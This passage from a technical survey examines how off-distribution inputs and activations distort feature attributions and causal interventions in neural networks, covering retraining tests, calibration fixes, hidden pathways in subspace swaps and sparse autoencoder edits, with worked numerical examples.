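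*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls unrealistic inputs a critical flaw of perturbation-based attribution. Its method, TimeX++, learns which parts of a series to keep and trains a generator to turn the result into a complete series, with a penalty if the generated series don't resemble real ones. The paper reports better results than competing methods on synthetic and real data. The training also rewards the generator when the network gives the completed series its original label. The generator might therefore add its own evidence for that label, which would make the kept parts look more informative than they are.

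### Retraining on altered images

The usual test of an image attribution, which removes the highest-ranked pixels, mixes lost information with the network's reaction to unfamiliar images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, separated the two by retraining. (The first author is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker who wrote with Mentch.) Their test, ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", has four steps:

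1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test data.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better ranking.

The new network is trained on images with average-coloured pixels, so it can learn that these pixels carry no information. Hooker and colleagues applied the test to ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, and trained 15 networks for each attribution method. The network's accuracy on intact images was 76.2%. The table gives the accuracy after they removed 90% of the pixels and retrained.

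| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.7% |
| Gradient | 67.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 67.5% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Squared gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 10.8% |

A new network trained on images with only a random tenth of their pixels kept most of the original accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy fell much further at every level of removal. Much of the fall in the usual test, which does not retrain the network, may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs, although the gap between the two results also reflects the new network's ability to find other useful pixels.

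Three common methods did worse than a random ranking, but their rankings may still have been informative about the original network. The removed pixels differ from image to image, and their outline may reveal the object. If a method removes a bird-shaped region, a new network can learn to recognise the shape of the hole, whereas random removal leaves no such clue. Hooker and colleagues also note that they tested only one type of network, one dataset and a small number of methods.

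A cheaper option is to prepare the network for the test in advance. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained a network once on a mixture of intact images and images with random pixels and squares set to zero. They then removed pixels in two orders, from most to least important and the reverse, and recorded the network's output for the predicted class. The area between the two curves measures the quality of a ranking, and a random ranking scores 0. These are the results for photographs of food:

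| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Training with masked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Smoothed gradient times input | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Squared smoothed gradient | 31.2 | 31.3 |

After ordinary training, the squared gradient ranked first and integrated gradients ranked near the bottom. After training with masked pixels, the three methods whose scores can be negative ranked far ahead of the others. A negative score marks a pixel as evidence against the predicted class, so removing that pixel should raise the output. This happened in the network trained with masked pixels, but in the ordinary network the output fell from the start, probably because the damage from setting pixels to zero outweighed the benefit of removing contrary evidence.

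The augmented network lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on the food images, 1.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 on the small CIFAR-10 images. More seriously, the two columns come from different networks. Training with masked pixels changes a network's gradients as well as its response to the test, so the attributions themselves may have improved. The method can't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

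### The trade-off between removal and realism

If retraining is impossible, the analyst might look for a replacement that removes all the information and still looks realistic to the network. *Back to the Baseline* tested 11 replacements for image pixels, including uniform noise, shuffling within the image, blurring and single colours, and found none that did both.

The study measured realism by the distance from the altered image to the closest training image in the network's internal representation. It measured information removal by how far the network's logits fell. The replacements that removed more information also moved images further from the training data.

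When features depend on one another, a replacement value that fits the other features must retain whatever information they contain about the original value. If two normal features, x1 and x2, have a correlation of 0.9, a value of x1 drawn conditionally on x2 still has a correlation of 0.81 with the original, because both depend on x2. A shuffled value has a correlation of 0 with the original but no longer fits x2.

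The paper illustrates this with a well-known example, a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An analyst who removes the snow and fills the gap with a generative model will get more snow, so the prediction stays the same and the snow appears irrelevant. If the analyst removes the dog, the model may fill that gap with snow too, which strengthens the evidence for "husky". Generators that imitate real photographs more faithfully hide this kind of dependence better.

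The trade-off affects how researchers rank attribution methods. The study applied more than 15 methods to a ResNet-50 network and over 2,000 ImageNet images. In the deletion test, which replaces pixels starting with the most important, the ranking changed greatly depending on what replaced the pixels. The ranking was much more stable in the insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first.

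That stability doesn't show that the insertion score is reliable. About 80% of the score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. A method can do well in the insertion test by quickly restoring whatever makes an image look normal to the network, and what needs restoring may be much the same for every replacement. The network also confidently assigned a class to most images made up entirely of replacement values, so the starting image isn't neutral.

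The study proposes a replacement tailored to each network. An optimiser searches for an image that makes all activations in the layer before the output zero and keeps the dataset's average mix of coarse and fine detail. The analyst then copies pixels from this image into the regions to be removed. On the study's two measures, this gave a better compromise than the other replacements.

However, those measures are closely related to the optimiser's objective. Zero activations mean by definition that the last layer receives no information, and they also limit the distance to the nearest training image. Pixels from an image that is neutral as a whole may not be neutral next to the remaining pixels of a real photograph. The optimiser may also miss the best solution, and the search must be repeated for every network.

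### Overconfidence on altered inputs

Another approach leaves the replacement unchanged and corrects the network's output. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases where it gives a probability of 80%. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows how a lack of calibration affects attributions that use cross-entropy loss.

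Suppose the network sees only the features in S, and fixed values replace the rest. Let H be the uncertainty about the label before seeing any features. The network's expected loss is H − I + C, where I is the information its output carries about the label and C is its calibration error. With every feature replaced, the output is constant and the loss is H + B, where B measures how far this constant output is from the true class frequencies. The predictive power of S is the difference between the two losses:

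v(S) = B + I − C.

A network that is overconfident on altered inputs can make useful features look harmful. For example, if two classes are equally common and the network gives each a probability of 50% when it receives no features, then B = 0. Suppose that, given the features in S, the network is always 99% confident but right only 80% of the time. Its information I is 0.19 and its calibration error C is 0.43, so v(S) is −0.24. If its confidence were 80%, C would be 0 and v(S) would be 0.19.

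Temperature scaling makes this kind of correction by dividing the network's outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. In the example, T = 3.3 turns 99% into 80%. Engineers normally choose T using intact data. Decker and colleagues choose a separate T for each level of removal, such as 0 to 10% of the features or 10 to 20%. Their method, ReCalX, needs a few hundred labelled examples. It never changes which class has the highest probability.

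They tested it on ImageNet classifiers with zeros as replacements. The table gives the largest calibration error over all levels of removal.

| Network | No correction | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Choosing the temperature on intact images made the ViT network worse, so good calibration on ordinary data does not guarantee good calibration on altered inputs. For most networks, errors grew with the share of features removed, but ResNet-50 was worst at low levels of removal. Blurring instead of inserting zeros reduced the uncorrected ViT's largest error from 0.262 to 0.037 but made no difference to ResNet-50.

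On tabular data with mean replacement, ReCalX reduced the largest error by between 7% and 92%. To test whether the attributions also improved, Decker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the model. On an electricity-price dataset, removing the top three features ranked by corrected Shapley values raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original values. Image attributions also changed less when the researchers changed the input slightly, although a stable attribution can still be wrong.

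The evidence for global scores is stronger than for explanations of single predictions. The paper proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the average squared error of a local explanation is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 ln(1/δ)). At 95% confidence, the last term is 4.9, but the squared error can't exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1. At this confidence level, the theorem therefore puts no useful limit on the error of a single explanation, even if calibration is perfect.

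Calibration also can't restore information that the network loses on strange inputs. When B and C are zero, the score equals I, which still depends on how well the network distinguishes the classes given a particular replacement. If black patches make the network confuse cats with dogs, a suitable temperature lowers its confidence but doesn't help it tell them apart.

### Predictions that drift towards one class

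Temperature scaling does not correct missingness bias, in which altered inputs push predictions towards a particular class, as with the brain scan in the first section. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias was systematic. As they blacked out more of the scans, the classifier increasingly predicted "healthy", even when they spared the central patches most likely to contain a tumour.

Such a drift affects every score. If blacking out a patch lowers the probability of "tumour" by 0.02 regardless of what the patch contains, then even empty background appears to be evidence of a tumour.

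Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class frequencies predicted for altered inputs and those predicted for intact ones. If a classifier labels half of the intact scans "healthy" and 90% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.37. This measure captures only changes in the overall frequencies, so it is zero when equal numbers of scans switch from "healthy" to "ill" and from "ill" to "healthy", even if many predictions change. Conversely, some drift towards "healthy" is reasonable if the patches hide tumours.

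Their correction, MCal, replaces the network's outputs z for an altered input with Wz + b. It fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction for the intact input. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change which class ranks highest. A four-class classifier, such as theirs for brain scans, needs only 20 new parameters, and fitting them took at most five seconds in their tests. The fitting problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

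MCal was tested on eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining on altered inputs did, but for brain scans retraining was best, with a bias of 0.0007. The comparison favoured MCal in one respect, because MCal had a separate correction for each level of removal, while the retrained model had to handle all levels at once. With a single correction for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining. For two of the tabular datasets, using a tree-based model's built-in support for missing values made the model's bias worse.

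The reduction in bias partly follows from how MCal works. When the fit is optimal, the average corrected probability of each class equals its frequency among the network's predictions for the intact fitting data, so the predicted frequencies should also move closer together.

A similar problem affects the test of the attributions. Sridhar and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked patches of the brain scans and measured how much confidence the network lost. The network lost less with MCal, for both LIME and SHAP. But MCal learns to reproduce the original prediction from incomplete scans, so it would tend to preserve confidence even if the ranking of patches had not improved. The retraining test that Decker and colleagues used is more informative, because it measures a ranking by the performance of new networks that don't include the correction.

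MCal applies the same correction to every input with a given share of features removed, so it can't fix errors that depend on which features are missing. It can also overfit when there are many classes, because its parameter count grows with the square of the number of classes. Like ReCalX, it requires the network's raw outputs, which some companies don't provide for the models they sell access to.

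## When a replaced activation gives a misleading answer

An activation can be off-distribution, just as an input can. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They show that common experiments produce divergent activations and examine when they lead to wrong conclusions about a network.

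### Combining two natural activations

Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations that real inputs of one class produce fill a disc of radius r. If two of these activations are at u and v relative to the centre, combining the first unit's value from u with the second unit's value from v gives (u1, v2), which is √(u1² + v2²) from the centre. In the worst case, with u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both activations are on the edge of the disc, but the combined one is at (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of combinations fall outside it.

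Grant and colleagues also prove a general result. Such swaps can never leave a region only if the region contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose any combination of values, each of which occurs in some natural activation.
2. Start with an activation that has the chosen first value. Copy in the second value from an activation that has it, then the third, and so on.
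3. If no swap leaves the region, the result is still inside after every step, and the last result is the chosen combination.

A convex region, which has no gaps or dents, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A square standing on one corner fails, because taking the first coordinate of its corner (1, 0) and the second coordinate of its corner (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the square. When the swap is learned, its axes are learned too, and the condition applies to those axes.

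The proof works for any vectors and changes only one coordinate at a time, so it also covers shuffled input features. Shuffling is certain to keep inputs within the data's support (the set of inputs that can occur) only if every combination of individually possible values can occur. The Monks datasets meet this condition, but the sine and cosine of the time of day do not. Even when inputs stay within the support, shuffling can make very rare combinations common, as it did with the two correlated normal features.

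### Divergence in language models

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. They tested it in 100 contexts, at four positions in the text and in every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own approximation of it. They compared 2,000 of these reconstructions with natural activations from one layer of the same model.
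- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns directions in the activation vector. Copying the amounts in those directions from another input should change the output in a specified way. They examined 1,000 such swaps in a model with 7 billion parameters.

They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the points of one set have to move to turn it into another set. For all three methods, this distance was larger between altered and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. The reconstructions, however, are not meant to change anything, so all of their divergence is error.

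### Divergence that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues give a condition under which a divergence does not affect later layers. If the next layer computes Wh from an activation h, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to h leaves the result unchanged. For instance, if the next layer uses only the sum of two units, the activations (3, 5) and (4, 4) produce the same output.

Nonlinear layers can also produce the same output after an activation changes. Suppose unit A is 1 when unit B is 1, and 5 when B is 3, and later layers use only the sign of B. Replacing B's value of 3 with 1 while A is 5 creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because 1 and 3 are both positive.

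Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. Changing (3, 5) to (4, 4) does not affect a claim about the next layer's output, but would mislead someone measuring how much each unit contributes to the sum. A researcher may also deliberately change an activation in an ignored direction to confirm that later layers ignore it.

### A unit that is silent on natural inputs

Harmful divergence can produce exactly the output that the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues construct a layer that receives four numbers, (a, b, c, d), and has three units. Each unit outputs its sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

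- Unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- Unit 2: b − 0.5
- Unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network adds up the three outputs and predicts class A if their sum is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
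| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered activations get a positive score, but B1's score comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. B1's score therefore doesn't show how the network recognises class A from natural activations.

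They then move the altered activations to the nearest point between A1 and A2, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score there is zero, and they take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the original effect. This test is too strict because it also removes the effect for B2, whose three units had the same values as for A1. The halfway point is an average of two class A activations, but the network does not assign it to class A.

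A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number t that depends on the context. The score of A is now unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, the score of B is always 0.25, and the score of C is unit 3 + t − 1. For the altered B1, A and B tie at 0.25, and the network picks A because it comes first. The prediction changes to C once t exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural activations C cannot win until t exceeds 1.25. An experiment in which t stays below 0.75 would miss this change, and testing every context is infeasible.

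### The dispute over subspace swaps

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described how learned swaps can act through a hidden pathway, an effect it calls an interpretability illusion. Its simplest example is a network whose hidden units h1, h2 and h3 have the values x, 0 and x, and whose output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Unit h1 has no effect on the output, h2 could affect it but is always zero, and h3 carries the signal.

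Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 but replaces the activation's component along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 with its value from an input of 5. h1 differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the swap divides this difference equally between h1 and h2, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied x itself, but the change came through h2, which the network never uses on natural inputs.

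They found a similar pattern in GPT-2-small, on the sentences about two people described earlier. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in the neurons in block 8 and once in the running total after that layer. The block has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of the neurons' dimensions have no effect on later layers. The table shows how far each swap lowered the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

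| What they swapped | Neurons in block 8 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the running total, "ignored" means that three attention heads central to the task do not read that part. Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as genuine because removing the ignored part makes little difference. In block 8, removing it eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly helps the model. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the block learned anything about names. They concede that the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but think this is unlikely to be true of every block where such a direction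 exists.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a correct explanation may include an ignored part. As evidence, they apply the removal test to h3, the genuine direction in the three-unit network. Removing the ignored part of h3 lowers the output from 5 to 1.8.

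That number depends on whether the direction is rescaled after the ignored part is removed. The removal shortens the direction from a length of 1 to 0.45, and Wu and colleagues do not rescale it. Rescaling it to 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output layer responds to only one direction, and what remains of both directions points along it. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails in this network, but for a different reason from the one they give.

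Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The swap in block 8 lowered the model's preference by 46.7% but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. By the first measure, lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction may fit only that pair, and the experiment did not test it on others.

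The two sides share authors. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), and Christopher Potts co-wrote both the reply and the paper by Grant and colleagues.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) address part of the dispute by comparing the effect of each learned swap with that of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. In six small language models, the learned swap had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

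Swapping part of an activation can change the output more than swapping all of it, because the rest of the activation may change the output in the opposite direction. Suppose two inputs differ by (1, 0) in a layer whose output is the sum of two units. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, because this also changes the second unit by 0.35, although the inputs do not differ there. Training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained swaps to match the effect of swapping the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. In their view, the excess can be interpreted either as an illusion or as evidence of a capacity that the network doesn't normally use.

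### Training swaps to stay near natural activations

Grant and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises divergence. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the properties the altered activation is supposed to have. The term is half the squared distance between the altered activation and this average, minus half their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two vectors point the same way. A weight sets how much the term counts relative to the usual loss, which rewards the intended output.

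In the 7-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced divergence without lowering the share of swaps that produced the intended output. Another test used artificial data with ten classes, two informative features and 16 noise features. In that test, a version restricted to the relevant directions, used alone, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised accuracy slightly, from 99.7% to 99.9%.

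The new loss also helped when swaps trained on closely spaced classes were tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. This does not prove that lower divergence caused the improvement, because the runs used three combinations of losses, which may differ in other ways.

The method requires researchers to know which natural activations have the right properties. For the language model, they had to generate a matching text for every swap. The average of those activations can also be a poor target. In the three-unit layer above, the average of A1 and A2 scores zero, so training towards it would produce an activation that the network does not assign to class A. Grant and colleagues call the method an initial step because it also reduces harmless divergence and cannot guarantee that no hidden pathway remains.

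### When reconstruction error hides the effect

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to remove one learned feature from an activation. The simplest way is to set the feature to zero and replace the activation with the resulting reconstruction, but this also inserts the autoencoder's error. Suppose an activation is (10, 4), its reconstruction is (9.5, 4.6), and the feature contributes (0, 0.3). Removing the feature should give (10, 3.7), but the new activation is (9.5, 4.3), so the second number rises instead of falling.

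Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, had this problem with a network that generates sequences of events in patients' records. Reconstruction introduced an error of about 10% at every position, which swamped the effects of single features. They solved it by adding only the intended change:

new activation = original + (reconstruction without the feature − full reconstruction).

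In the example, this gives (10, 4) + (9.5, 4.3) − (9.5, 4.6) = (10, 3.7). If the researcher changes no features, the two reconstructions cancel and the activation is unchanged. In the reported experiments, this method lowered the noise in an odds ratio from ±0.43 to ±0.005, a factor of 86. The altered activation can still be off-distribution, and it keeps any information about the feature that the autoencoder failed to capture.

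They used the method to study warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and so raises a measurement called INR. Removing features that represent a high INR should weaken the association between warfarin and INR in the generated records, which would give negative numbers in this table. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen features.

| Alteration | INR features | Random features, average | Random features, range |
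|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, intended change only | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, intended change only | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled change | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

With full reconstruction, the effect had the wrong sign. The other three effects were negative, as expected, but none was clearly outside the range for random features. The result of −0.140 would look impressive only without the controls. An earlier study of the same network put the whole association at 0.052, so altering random features was enough, on average, to cancel it.

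### Checks on an activation experiment

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting each learned effect as a multiple of the effect of swapping the whole activation, which takes only a few runs of the network per pair of inputs. If only the learned swap has an effect at some place in the network, that effect is not evidence that the network uses that place. They found 4,300 such places, where the learned effect was typically about 4% of the effect of changing the whole input.

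This comparison can miss a hidden pathway. In another example by Grant and colleagues, the output is a − b + (c + d)/2, and a and b are equal for every natural input, so they cancel. Copying only b from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to −1, and so does copying the whole activation. Copying a and b together leaves the output at 1, which shows that the first result came from making a and b unequal. Researchers should also swap a unit together with any others whose values closely track its own.

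A researcher can measure divergence by comparing the distance from each altered activation to the nearest natural ones with the usual distance between natural activations. A large distance is a warning, but it does not show whether the divergence is harmful. In the three-unit layer, the altered B1 and B2 are both 0.87 from the nearest class A activation, but only B1 activates unit 3. Recording which units become active only after the replacement would reveal this difference.

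Grant and colleagues also suggest isolating the part of an altered activation that does not fit its natural neighbours and adding it to many other natural activations. If the output never changes, the divergence is probably harmless, at least in the contexts tested.

Random controls show how large an effect can be without the proposed mechanism. For a learned direction, researchers can repeat the search in a network with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did. For selected features, they can alter the same number of randomly chosen features, but they need enough random sets to reach a low p-value. Sainsbury and colleagues used between 10 and 20 sets per experiment. With 10 sets, an effect larger than all of the random ones has a p-value of 1/11, or about 9%. A p-value of 5% requires at least 19 sets, and 1% requires at least 99.
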